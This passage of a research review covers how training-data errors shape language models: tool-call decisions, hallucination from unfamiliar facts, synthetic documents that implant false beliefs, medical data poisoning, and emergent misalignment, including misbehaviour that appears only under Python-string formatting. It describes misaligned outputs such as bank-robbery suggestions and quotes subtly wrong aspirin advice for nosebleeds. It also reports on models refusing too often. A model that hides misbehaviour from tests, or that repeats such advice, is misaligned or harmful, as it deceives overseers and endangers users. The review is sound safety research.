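The evidence that seeing mistakes helps is mostly indirect. Slinko and colleagues compared masking the harmful steps with imitating them and with discarding the failed attempts. A direct test would compare masking the mistakes with removing only the mistakes from the same trajectories. Wu and colleagues' experiments on arithmetic and Sudoku give reason to doubt that seeing mistakes helps, because student models that had learned to correct planted mistakes mostly failed to correct their own.

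Masking also can't teach a behaviour that the data lacks. If the teacher always guessed missing dates, the data has no examples of asking for them. The student may learn to cancel a wrong booking after the user complains, but its first response to a request without a date will depend on how it behaved before this training and on the training examples where the request was complete and calling the tool was right.

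### Examples of not calling

*When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) trains student models directly on when not to call a tool. It distinguishes four responses to a request: calling a tool, asking for a missing detail, saying that the available tools can't help, and answering directly. It uses only requests that need a tool, such as questions about current information, so a direct answer is always made up.

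The researchers built the examples from requests that already had a correct tool call. For examples where the model being trained should ask for a missing detail, they had a language model rewrite the request without one of the required details. For examples where it should decline, they had the language model write a related request that the tool couldn't fulfil. The examples therefore lie close to the boundary between requests that warrant a call and requests that don't. The researchers estimate that 92% of the questions and 94% of the answers are of good quality, so a few errors remain.

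Ross and colleagues then trained student models with 4 and 8 billion parameters in three ways. The first, the baseline, used public tool-use data, and the second added the new examples through ordinary fine-tuning. The third applied preference training to the baseline, using pairs of right and wrong responses to the same request to make the student favour the right one.

| Student | Training | Right response on When2Call | Correct calls on BFCL | Made no call on BFCL when no tool fits |
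|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | Public data | 47.8% | 57.9% | 41.1% |
| 4 billion | New examples added | 67.8% | 51.7% | 67.5% |
| 4 billion | Preference training | 69.1% | 54.0% | 77.4% |
| 8 billion | Public data | 49.1% | 62.2% | 36.3% |
| 8 billion | New examples added | 68.2% | 57.5% | 61.0% |
| 8 billion | Preference training | 70.0% | 62.5% | 78.1% |

Fine-tuning on the new examples made the students much better at not calling a tool when they shouldn't, but the students also made fewer correct calls. Preference training prevented this decline in the larger student and reduced it in the smaller one. A pair of responses shows the student what to avoid as well as what to do, which may help it learn more precisely when to call a tool. But the preference dataset was also larger, and it included pairs in which a correct call was preferred to one with missing or wrong arguments. These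 pairs may have preserved the students' ability to make calls.

### Changing the share of no-call examples

The share of training examples in which no function fits the request strongly affects when a student model calls a function and when it doesn't. *Hammer* (2024) varied this share while training Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on 10,000 examples. As the student got better at recognising requests that no function fitted, it got worse at calling functions.

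*Magnet* (2025) varied the share of training examples without tool calls, keeping 28,000 examples with calls and adding between 2,000 and 10,000 without, or 6.7% to 26.3% of the total. A share of 15% to 17% gave the best compromise between declining unsuitable requests and completing longer tasks. Ross and colleagues got their best results with a much higher share, one third. The best share probably depends on the model and on how similar the requests that need a call are to those that don't.

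The trade-off can be extreme in very small models. *HobbyLM* (2026) describes a model with 500 million parameters that initially avoided making a call in only 15.3% of cases where no function fitted the request. This rose to 90.7% after its developers added longer tool-use conversations, which made up 21% of the training data. But its accuracy on simple requests that do need a call fell from 22.7% to 0.7%. The model had learned to avoid making calls in almost all cases, so its developers now force it to make one whenever tools are available.

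A dataset can also teach a model to call tools when it shouldn't, even if every example is correct. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes a student model trained on 14,999 public trajectories, all of which contained a tool call. After training, the student tended to call a tool when a request matched the tool's topic but not its function. The original model had handled such requests better, but fine-tuning only on calls overwrote this ability. Removing errors from the trajectories couldn't have prevented this, because the student needed examples of declining to call a tool.

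In these experiments, researchers varied how many no-call examples the student saw, but not how many of those examples were right. To test subtle errors in deciding when to call a tool, they could keep the requests fixed, for instance 1,000 bookings without a date, and vary how many are paired with a call that guesses the date instead of a question asking for it. The existing results suggest that this would affect students, since a fairly small share of the data can change how often they call.

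### Calls where none was wanted

Greenstein and colleagues examined the errors their three students made on the 240 BFCL requests for which no available function fits. In every error, the student called a function when it should have called none. The student trained on the varied data did this 17 times, the one trained on ToolAce 11 times, and the one trained on APIGen 6 times. The function it called usually resembled the request in its name or parameters. For example, the student trained on the varied data responded to "Find out about traffic laws in Texas" by calling a function named lawsuit_search.

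That student had the best overall score on BFCL but made the most unwanted calls, so an average over all types of request can hide that a model is worse at deciding when to call a tool. The differences are small in absolute terms, though, and all three students did much better than the model before fine-tuning, which got only 1.3% of these requests right.

The BFCL requests are also fairly easy. Greenstein and colleagues wrote harder ones for their own dataset, including requests that fit a function but lack a required detail. For example, "Book a flight leaving Paris tomorrow" gives no destination. On the examples in that dataset where the right response was to call no function, the student trained on ToolAce was right 40.5% of the time and the one trained on APIGen 69.4%. The same students had scored 95.4% and 97.5% on BFCL's unsuitable requests. Ross and colleagues likewise found that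 a good score on those BFCL requests doesn't guarantee a good score on When2Call. A student can learn to ignore plainly irrelevant tools and still guess when the right tool is available but a detail is missing.

### The effect of one wrong argument

How much harm such a guess does depends on whether the agent notices and corrects it. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested whether agents do this, without training any models. Seven models, including GPT-4.1-mini and DeepSeek-V3, carried out tasks with simulated weather, calendar and medical tools. In one run of each task, a program intercepted the first tool call and replaced one argument with a valid but wrong value, such as Manchester for London or a date 180 days off. The agent then received the result of the altered call and carried on.

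Across 1,085 pairs of runs, the share of failed tasks rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. Many of these runs never executed a call, often because the model wrote its final answer before the tool could run, so the change had no effect on them. In the 376 pairs where the altered run made at least one call and all its calls were valid, the failure rate rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. This comparison is less clean than the one for all pairs because it selects pairs by what happened after the change.

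The agents rarely recovered. In 286 pairs, the task succeeded without the change and failed with it. In 157 of these, the agent completed the necessary calls but never repeated the altered call with the right value. The agents had sent the right value themselves, so they had less reason to look for a mistake than an agent that had guessed. But an agent that believes its own guess may be no more likely to question the result.

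LLM judges barely distinguished the altered runs from the normal ones. Gurram had three models judge the final answers by majority vote, using short task descriptions that didn't contain the correct values. The judges rejected 67.2% of the answers from the normal runs and 69.7% from the altered ones, a difference that could be due to chance. A developer who filtered training data with these judges would discard trajectories with the wrong argument hardly more often than those without it.

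In 360 of 945 tasks (38%), the "correct" calls stored in the task files contradicted the user's request, often because the task generator had drawn different values for the request and the answer. Gurram therefore worked out the correct calls from the requests. The agents succeeded in 46.8% of the unaltered runs by this standard, but would have succeeded in only 27.5% by the stored calls. Scoring against the stored calls would penalize a student that had learned to copy the user's details exactly, which could hide the benefit of cleaner training data.

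## Experiments with false and unfamiliar facts

A training example can contain a fact that has no basis in anything the student learned earlier, just as an invented booking date has no basis in the user's request. Training on such a fact may teach the student to guess, even if the fact is true.

A fact check would catch the wrong date for the Suez Canal, but it would pass "Hubbard County" as the answer to "Where is Benedict located?", because that is true. Suppose, though, that the student has never been trained on text about Benedict, a small community in Minnesota. It can lower its loss on this example only by making "Hubbard County" more probable, even though nothing in its earlier training supports that answer. It can do this by memorising the answer or by learning to answer such questions with any plausible county. In the second case, it would also give plausible counties for places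 that aren't in the training data.

### How true answers can teach guessing

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, describe this habit as a blind guess. If the student can't tell the answers to unfamiliar questions apart, the best it can do is give all of them the same distribution P, chosen to minimise the total loss:

P = argmin Σᵢ L(P, yᵢ)

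The sum runs over the unfamiliar examples, and yᵢ is the recorded answer to example i. As with right and wrong tokens, the student gets the lowest loss by copying the proportions in the data. If the answers to unfamiliar multiple-choice questions are spread evenly over A, B, C and D, the student should give each letter 25%. If they are split evenly between B and C, it should give those two 50% each, which halves its loss from 1.39 to 0.69.

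The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on both versions. They measured how unfamiliar a question was by testing how well the model could answer it before fine-tuning. On familiar test questions, both students favoured the right letter. As the questions became less familiar, the first student's answers approached an even spread across the letters, and the second's approached an even split between B and C. The training examples that the students couldn't have answered before fine-tuning determined how they guessed on new questions.

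Models that grade text can learn the same behaviour. Kang and colleagues trained one grader on responses from GPT-3.5, which included true facts unfamiliar to the grader, and it then scored unfamiliar claims far too highly. They trained a second on responses from its own base model, whose claims about unfamiliar subjects were mostly false, and it didn't overrate unfamiliar claims. The researchers then used the graders to train models to write biographies, in which 53% of the facts were true with the first grader and 64% with the second. For film and book plots, the figures were 54% and 80%.

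### Varying the share of unknown facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested a conjecture by Schulman (2023) and others that new facts in fine-tuning data teach a model to make things up. They used PaLM 2-S, a Google model, and questions built from Wikidata, a public database. To find out what the model knew, they asked each question with ten different sets of worked examples, taking one greedy answer and 16 sampled ones each time. They counted a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was right. They divided the known facts by whether the greedy answers were always, sometimes or never right.

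They then fine-tuned copies of the model on datasets of equal size, each drawn from one category. The table shows the share of test questions the copies answered correctly, both when the researchers stopped training at the best score on separate development questions and when they trained for 50 passes over the data. The last two columns cover only questions that the original model always got right.

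| Greedy answers before fine-tuning | All questions, stopped early | All questions, 50 passes | Well-known facts, stopped early | Well-known facts, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Sometimes right | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Never right, but some sampled answers were | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

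Although every training answer was true, long training on unfamiliar facts made the student wrong on almost half of the facts it had previously recalled most reliably. The harm appeared late in training because the student learned unfamiliar facts much more slowly than familiar ones. When training mixed the two kinds of fact and stopped early, the student had learned few of the unfamiliar ones, and removing them from the data made almost no difference.

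The researchers fitted a line to the results after each pass, where k and u are the shares of the dataset made up of known and unknown examples that the student had learned:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

When a student learns unknown facts that make up another tenth of the dataset, its accuracy therefore falls by about 0.8 points. The pattern also appeared, less than half as strongly, on seven kinds of question that were not in the training data. For example, learning where a place is located can make a student worse at naming a company's founder.

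### Guessing or forgetting

These students always had to answer, and the tests mostly measured what happened to facts they already knew. Lower accuracy could mean that they had learned to guess, or that training on new facts had damaged their knowledge of the old ones. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) argue for the second explanation in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*.

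They first reproduced the effect with Qwen2.5-1.5B. Training on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts raised accuracy on other well-known facts to 93% and then lowered it by about 15 points as the student learned the unknown ones. Without the unknown facts, accuracy stayed high.

Next, they taught students the countries of invented places. Some had names assembled from parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". With a million invented places, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points when students learned the name-like places, but by no more than 4 when they learned the identifiers. The two kinds should have done similar harm if students had only learned to answer without a basis. With 10,000 places, the researchers also tried two mixtures of name parts and identifier parts. Across the four kinds of name, accuracy fell by 2.1, 3.8, 7.2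 and 10.3 points, with larger losses when the model's internal representations of the invented and real places were more similar.

A simple model of memory explains why similarity matters. Suppose the student stores each fact as a link between a representation of the place and an answer. A training step on a new place then changes the score of an answer for an old place by

Δ = η · a · ρ

Here η is the size of the training step, a depends on the answers involved, and ρ is the overlap between the two places' representations. Training the model that Bergadena is in Greece also shifts its answer for Milan towards Greece, because ρ is large. Training on an identifier produces an equally large update, but shifts the answer for Milan less because the identifier's representation overlaps little with Milan's.

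This is good evidence that interference causes much of the forgetting, but it doesn't refute Kang and colleagues' account. They claim students guess when they recognise a question as unfamiliar, and a random identifier is very easy to recognise as unfamiliar. A student could learn to guess a country for every identifier and still answer normally about Milan. Kaplan and colleagues also didn't test whether their students guessed more about places they had never encountered.

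*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports signs of behaviour closer to guessing. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on invented biographies, so they could control which people appeared in its training data. They then fine-tuned it on questions about birth years, death years, university subjects and universities. When all the questions about one of these attributes concerned people absent from the biographies, the model's accuracy on that attribute for people in the biographies fell by more than half.

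The overall share of unknown facts mattered less than whether an attribute had any known facts. Adding unknown examples did little harm until they dominated, provided the attribute's known examples were kept, but even a few did severe harm once the known examples were removed. The student's attention to the person's name also fell when it produced an answer, as we would expect if it were answering from the wording of the question. Adding a few known facts late in training repaired much of the damage.

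Developers can also limit the damage without removing the new facts. Kaplan and colleagues saved a copy of the student after one pass over known facts, then added a penalty for moving the student's output probabilities away from the copy's. This cut the loss of accuracy from 15 points to about 2, and the student still learned nearly all the new facts. On 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of model-written instructions and responses, ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy on known facts from 82.0% to 79.5%, while fine-tuning with the penalty raised it to 85.2%.

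### Relabelling unfamiliar questions "I don't know"

None of these students was trained on examples of admitting ignorance. *R-Tuning* (2023) describes an early way to supply them, by finding the training questions that the student can't answer and training it to decline questions beyond its knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues tried this with a dataset in which half the facts were unknown to the student, and replaced the answers for that half with "I don't know". Their figures imply the following results for every 100 test questions.

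| Training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers, stopped early | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0 |
| Relabelled, stopped early | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 |
| True answers, 50 passes | 38.8 | 61.2 | 0 |
| Relabelled, 50 passes | 34.4 | 21.2 | 44.4 |

With early stopping, relabelling prevented about 35 wrong answers but also about 7 right ones. In both relabelled runs, the student was right on 61.8% of the questions it answered, so relabelling kept longer training from making its answers less reliable.

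To teach a model when to decline, the "I don't know" labels have to go on unfamiliar examples. Kang and colleagues trained one model with "I don't know" as the answer to unfamiliar trivia questions, and another with the same number of "I don't know" answers placed at random. The first model declined more often as questions became less familiar, while the second declined about equally often whether or not it was likely to know the answer.

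Relabelling can also make a student refuse to answer too often. In *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) report that it lowered accuracy by more than a third on two sets of trivia questions, from 45.05% to 28.57% on one and from 24.65% to 15.93% on the other.

They identify two causes. One is that the student may barely distinguish between questions on opposite sides of the boundary. It may give the right opening date for the Suez Canal but not for the Corinth Canal, and training then pairs two very similar questions with opposite kinds of response. The other is that the student changes during training while the labels stay fixed. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct only on questions it already answered well, then rechecked multiple-choice questions on which it had originally given the right answer a probability below one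 half. That probability had risen for 69% of them. Some had presumably become answerable, although the 69% would also include smaller rises, such as from 10% to 20%. Their method leaves out questions on which the student improves in this way and relabels those where its answers are both wrong and inconsistent.

This makes "I don't know" an unusual label, because whether it is right depends on the student model. If one developer relabels a dataset for a small model and another uses it to train a larger one, the larger model learns to decline questions it could have answered, and checking the dataset against an encyclopedia would not reveal the problem.

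### Which examples move the boundary

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, searched fine-tuning data for the examples that most affect whether a model abstains, meaning that it declines to answer questions that have no known answer or rest on a false premise. They used influence functions, which estimate how a slight change in an example's weight would alter the trained model. In one example that scored as discouraging abstention, the question was whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know?", and the recorded response compared them anyway.

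The researchers selected 2.5% of the data by this score and retrained four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Deleting the examples or doubling their weight had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Replacing their responses worked much better. The models abstained more when the new responses were abstentions and less when they were answers. Both effects were larger than those from rewriting randomly chosen examples.

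If this also holds for a teacher's mistakes, correcting a few hundred guesses could change a student that would guess anyway, while deleting them may have little effect. But Luo and colleagues chose which responses to rewrite based on influence, not on whether the original response was wrong. Their main score also covers only unanswerable questions, so it doesn't count needless refusals.

The boundary can also depend on a cue unrelated to knowledge. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half of the training prompts included an instruction to say "I don't know" if a question was unanswerable. When the test prompts lacked this instruction, accuracy on unanswerable questions was zero.

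In reinforcement learning, the rewards directly determine when a model should abstain. Kang and colleagues gave one student 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one or for abstaining. A random guess among four options then scores −1.75 on average, so even guessing is better than abstaining. They gave another student 0 for abstaining. Answering with a chance p of being right then scores 2p − 3(1 − p) on average, which is better than abstaining only if p is above 60%. On unfamiliar questions, the first student guessed and the second mostly abstained. *Abstain-R1* (2026) adds a reward for correctly stating what information is missing, which is close to what a booking assistant should do when the user gives no date.

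### Documents that state false facts

Researchers often study false facts with *synthetic document fine-tuning*. A language model writes thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other documents set in a world where a false claim is true, and the student model trains on them. Researchers say the student believes the claim if it consistently answers and acts as though the claim were true.

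In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B this way on 24 false claims, one at a time. Each training set had 40,000 documents about the claim and 40,000 ordinary web pages. One claim was that cakes are usually baked at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers then gave the trained models tasks where the claim mattered but wasn't mentioned, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. The models generally used the false claims in such tasks, except for some of the most absurd claims.

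Most of the beliefs also survived direct challenges. The researchers told the students that they had been trained on something false and should reason from first principles, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns. Letting a different student, Qwen3-32B, reason for up to 1,200 tokens made almost no difference. Models give up claims more easily when they have only read them in the prompt. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports that even a model trained to accept such claims gave way under repeated objections more readily than one trained on 10,000 documents about a single claim.

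In early experiments for *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), however, students reliably stated an implanted belief when asked about it but often didn't act on it in other tasks. Slocum and colleagues' results suggest that the variety of the training documents affects how widely students apply a belief. With the total fixed at 40,000 documents, more variety hardly changed students' answers to direct questions but made them apply the claim much more widely.

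### Plausibility

Slocum and colleagues grouped their claims by how strongly the student's existing knowledge contradicted them. In a separate test, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on 20 false and 20 true claims together. They then looked for a single direction in the model's activations that could distinguish the false claims from the true ones.

| Kind of claim | Example | Held up when challenged | Distinguishable from true claims |
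|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Yes | None |
| Earlier event | Golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Yes | 2 of 5 |
| Technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly | All |
| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often not | All |

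The student trained on the claim about gravity used the false law to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Across all 24 claims, the probability the original model assigned to the false option in multiple-choice questions explained about 60% of the variation in how well training worked. This suggests that training instils subtle errors more easily, because they are usually plausible. The wrong Suez Canal date, for example, contradicts text the student has read but nothing basic about how the world works.

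How believable the source looked made no clear difference, whether the documents attributed the claims to well-known institutions, invented ones or nobody. It helped when the documents stated the claim directly and agreed with each other.

### One falsehood repeated, or many scattered

Accidental errors rarely meet those conditions. In Slocum and colleagues' tests, students typically adopted a claim only after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents that all supported it. A teacher that makes random mistakes might state thousands of different falsehoods once each, while other text gives the right facts. Abreu and colleagues' simulated experts resemble such a teacher more closely, and their scattered falsehoods largely cancelled out under greedy decoding.

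A large corpus could contain enough copies of a systematic mistake to affect a model trained on it. Slocum and colleagues' documents were about 500 tokens long. At that length, the 8 trillion synthetic tokens that DatologyAI generated for one family of models would make 16 billion documents. If a teacher model repeated a false claim in one of every 1.6 million documents, the corpus would contain 10,000 copies. The copies would still be far more diluted than in the experiments, where documents about the claim made up half of the training data. Correct statements elsewhere in the corpus could also outnumber them.

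Researchers could test the effect of accidental errors directly by training a student model on correct text with several thousand falsehoods mixed in, each stated once or twice. They could then check whether the student repeats the falsehoods, and whether it also makes up facts on subjects where its training data was right.

### Effects beyond the false claim

The blog post *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* describes a test of whether training on false claims affects a model's handling of truth in general. The test used a probe that scores any statement from 0 (false) to 1 (true). The probe is a direction in Llama-3 8B's internal activations, computed by subtracting the average for false statements from the average for true ones. The table shows average scores for 40 simple statements, such as "The Great Wall of China is in China", after different kinds of fine-tuning.

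| Fine-tuning data | True statements | False statements | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| False baking advice | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.78 |
| Invented dwarf planet | 0.76 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Mathematics that depends on location | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| Travel-booking dialogues | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.88 |
| Ordinary assistant conversations | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.89 |
| Correct mathematics problems | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

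True and false statements became harder to separate after training on each of the three false datasets, and fitting a new probe to the trained models didn't remove the effect. But training on correct mathematics also narrowed the gap by 0.13, almost as much as the average of 0.15 for the false datasets, so unfamiliar text may cause part of the change. A score of 0.70 is also far from 0.03, so the result doesn't show that the model would confuse true and false statements in its answers.

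The false claims only sometimes spread to related statements. After training on the claim that mathematics depends on location, the 8-billion-parameter model's average score for 20 statements that would follow from it rose by 0.16. After training on the other two datasets, its scores for related statements fell slightly. The 3-billion-parameter model's scores for related statements shifted in the expected direction on all three datasets, but its scores for unrelated statements shifted too.

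### Medical misinformation in pretraining data

Ordinary tests can miss the effect of false claims in training data. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, planted medical misinformation in a popular pretraining dataset. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, an overview article, the misinformation made up 0.001% of the data. Harmful responses to prompts designed to provoke them rose by 4.8%, but scores on standard language benchmarks didn't change.

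Even 0.001% of a two-trillion-token corpus is 20 million tokens, as many as Slocum and colleagues used to implant one claim. The misinformation was also concentrated on medical topics, where it could outweigh correct text more easily than if it had been spread over the whole corpus. A general benchmark has few questions on any one of these topics, so the harm may not show in its average score.

Checking the model's responses against a database of established medical relationships worked better. This caught 91.9% of the harmful responses, and 81.3% of the responses it flagged were harmful.

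## Experiments with subtly wrong advice and broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it behave harmfully on unrelated requests, an effect that Betley and colleagues named *emergent misalignment* in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with insecure code and no warning. In conversations unrelated to code, the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

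### Correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong advice

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) then tested whether ordinary bad advice has the same effect. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 requests in each of eight domains: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. For every request, GPT-4o also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one.

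One request comes from a user who gets nosebleeds after using a sauna. The obviously wrong answer recommends more time in the sauna so that the body gets used to the heat. The subtly wrong answer recommends a low-dose aspirin beforehand to thin the blood and keep vessels from bursting. This advice sounds medical, but thinner blood makes a nosebleed harder to stop. An error like this could injure someone, unlike a wrong date for the Suez Canal.

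The researchers fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers and gave each copy 44 test prompts, such as a request for ten ways to make money quickly. A grader model counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Every set of wrong answers produced misaligned models, and no set of correct answers did. A model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

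Training on subtly wrong answers produced slightly more misalignment on average than training on obviously wrong ones, but the grading may explain the difference. Models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd or satirical answers, which the researchers counted as incoherent and replaced with new samples. Suppose such a model gives 50 harmless answers, 30 malicious ones and 20 absurd ones. Its misalignment rate is 50% if the absurd answers count as misaligned, but 37.5% if they are replaced with new samples that have the same mix of harmless and malicious answers as the rest. The obviously wrong data may therefore have done at least as much damage, some of it in absurd answers that the score excludes.

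On a broader set of 179 prompts, models trained on subtle errors were less likely to recommend illegal actions or answer absurdly than models trained on more obvious errors. The subtle errors were still unsafe to train on.

### How much wrong data it takes

Wang and colleagues tested how many wrong answers it takes to cause misalignment by varying their share in a dataset of 6,000 examples. With subtly wrong health advice, misalignment appeared once 25% of the answers were wrong. With insecure code, it took 75%, and the misalignment was mild. The researchers warn that these figures are not safe limits. When only 5% of the answers were wrong, the test found no misaligned answers, but the model's internal activity had already increased along a direction associated with misalignment.

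Tests with general questions can also miss misbehaviour that depends on context. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. On the usual test questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90% of the data. The researchers then asked the same questions but told the model to format its answer as a Python string, which resembles the coding examples. With 20% insecure code in the training data, 22.3% of these answers were misaligned, and some misalignment remained even with 5%.

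Wang and colleagues tried to repair a model misaligned by insecure code by training it on good data for 35 steps of four examples each. Misaligned answers fell to almost none after training on secure code and to 0.5% after training on correct health advice. However, the model repaired with health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. The health advice may mainly have suppressed the spread of the bad behaviour without undoing what the model had learned about code.

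Dubiński and colleagues repaired their misaligned models with up to 10,000 good conversations. GPT-4o then passed the usual test, but with the Python formatting it still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times as often as without it. That rate is low, so the repair had removed most of the problem. *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (2026) describes a related risk when developers blend the parameters of a misaligned model with those of a harmlessly trained one. The broad misbehaviour disappears before the narrow kind the model was trained on, so a developer who tests only for the broad kind may conclude too early that the model is safe.

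### The thresholds reported by Ouyang and colleagues

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, also tested how many wrong answers a model can tolerate in its training data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples about finance, health, law or code, of which 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% were correct. The wrong answers in each set were either all obvious or all subtle, though the code sets had only obvious ones. An LLM judge then scored each model on 100 questions from its domain, and a separate test measured misalignment.

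Their account of the results contradicts itself. In the abstract, they write that making 10% to 25% of the data wrong "dramatically" degrades performance in the domain but does not affect moral alignment. In the results section, they call the effect of the same amounts on both performance and alignment "insignificant". In the discussion, they write that dangerous and misaligned outputs rose by an order of magnitude at these levels.

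The researchers' description of the curves fits the results section best. In finance, health and law, performance rises steeply as the share of correct data goes from 10% to 25%, then levels off. Misalignment becomes noticeable only when more than 75% of the answers are wrong, and for code it doesn't change. They may have confused 10% to 25% correct data with 10% to 25% wrong data when they wrote the abstract.

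The warning about small amounts of wrong data has another weakness. In the graphs, the point for 100% correct data shows GPT-4o without any fine-tuning. That model gave one dangerous answer to the 400 domain questions, and most of the fine-tuned models did worse, even those trained on 90% correct data. The difference could come from the wrong answers or from the fine-tuning itself. A copy trained on 6,000 correct answers would separate the two explanations, but the researchers don't report training one.

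Subtle errors weren't consistently more harmful than obvious ones. When most of the data was wrong, models trained on subtle errors performed better in the domain they were trained on than models trained on obvious errors. They were more misaligned in finance and law, but not in health.

With 25% wrong data, Ouyang and colleagues found little misalignment, whereas OpenAI's researchers found some in the health domain. The two studies used different training settings. Ouyang and colleagues also used greedy decoding, which can hide less probable responses, while OpenAI's researchers sampled answers.

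### A persona inside the model

Researchers disagree about why the misbehaviour spreads. Wang and colleagues looked for a cause inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many directions, each ideally corresponding to a recognisable concept. From 2.1 million directions, they picked the 1,000 whose activation had increased most in misaligned models and tested the effect of each.

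The direction with the strongest effect is most active in ordinary text when a morally dubious character is speaking, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model give misaligned answers, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed such answers. Among the models they compared, every misaligned model showed a larger rise in this direction than any aligned model.

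One proposed explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of speaker during pretraining, and fine-tuning on bad advice can then lower the loss by strengthening a character who would give such advice. The same character would also recommend crimes such as robbing a bank, so the model's behaviour changes on other subjects too. Subtle and obvious errors seem to strengthen somewhat different characters. Obvious errors tended to strengthen directions in the model's activations linked to sarcasm, while subtle ones strengthened a direction linked to understatement.

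*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) supports the idea that the relevant directions exist before fine-tuning. But one of its controls shows that such measurements can easily mislead. Training on bad advice from four domains raised one measure of broad misalignment by 128 units, while training on an equally large mixture of four harmless domains raised it by 115, so about nine tenths of the apparent effect didn't require bad advice.

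### Distance from the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the misbehaviour is ordinary generalisation from the training data. They took 822 prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. For each one, they measured how far the original model's internal representation of the prompt lay from the average representation of the prompts used for fine-tuning:

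distance = 1 − cos(prompt, average training prompt)

The distance is 0 when the two representations point in the same direction, because their cosine is then 1. After fine-tuning, the models answered nearby prompts more harmfully than distant ones. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73. The original models' answers showed almost no correlation (−0.07).

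This correlation overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a single prompt. The researchers averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at similar distances before correlating them with distance, and they report the correlation from the layer of each model where it was strongest. Still, the trend appeared across many layers and in all 12 combinations.

The format of the training data also affected misalignment. Li and colleagues rewrote advice as coding tasks, for instance by turning a false claim about who may donate blood into a function that checks eligibility. They also rewrote insecure code as answers to requests for advice. With the same content, using the coding format instead of the advice format cut the rate of misalignment on the usual questions by 52.5% on average. Those questions mostly ask for advice or opinions, so they resemble training data written as advice more closely.

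Their results also count against the idea that a single persona works the same way in every misaligned model. In one family of models, the internal directions behind misalignment from medical and financial advice were similar (cosine similarity 0.77), but those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing a medical model's own direction lowered its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the direction found in an insecure-code model raised the medical model's rate to 15.3%.

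The fine-tuned models were also compared with models that had only been instructed to be evil. The instructed models were harmful at all distances, and their correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged only −0.08, compared with −0.75 for the fine-tuned models on the same prompts.

### Where the bad behaviour stops

The two accounts differ on where a fine-tuned model should misbehave. If fine-tuning mainly strengthens a character, the model should misbehave wherever that character would, even on subjects far from the training data. If the effect depends on distance from the training data, misbehaviour should fade as requests become less like the training examples. A developer who trained a model on bad car advice would then find most of the harm in its answers to other requests for practical advice, and less in its answers on, say, mathematics.

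Dubiński and colleagues found that misbehaviour was more confined to a particular context when similar training examples were harmless. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were normal. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user was bored on a road trip. The harmless recipes seem to have taught the model where the bad behaviour didn't apply.

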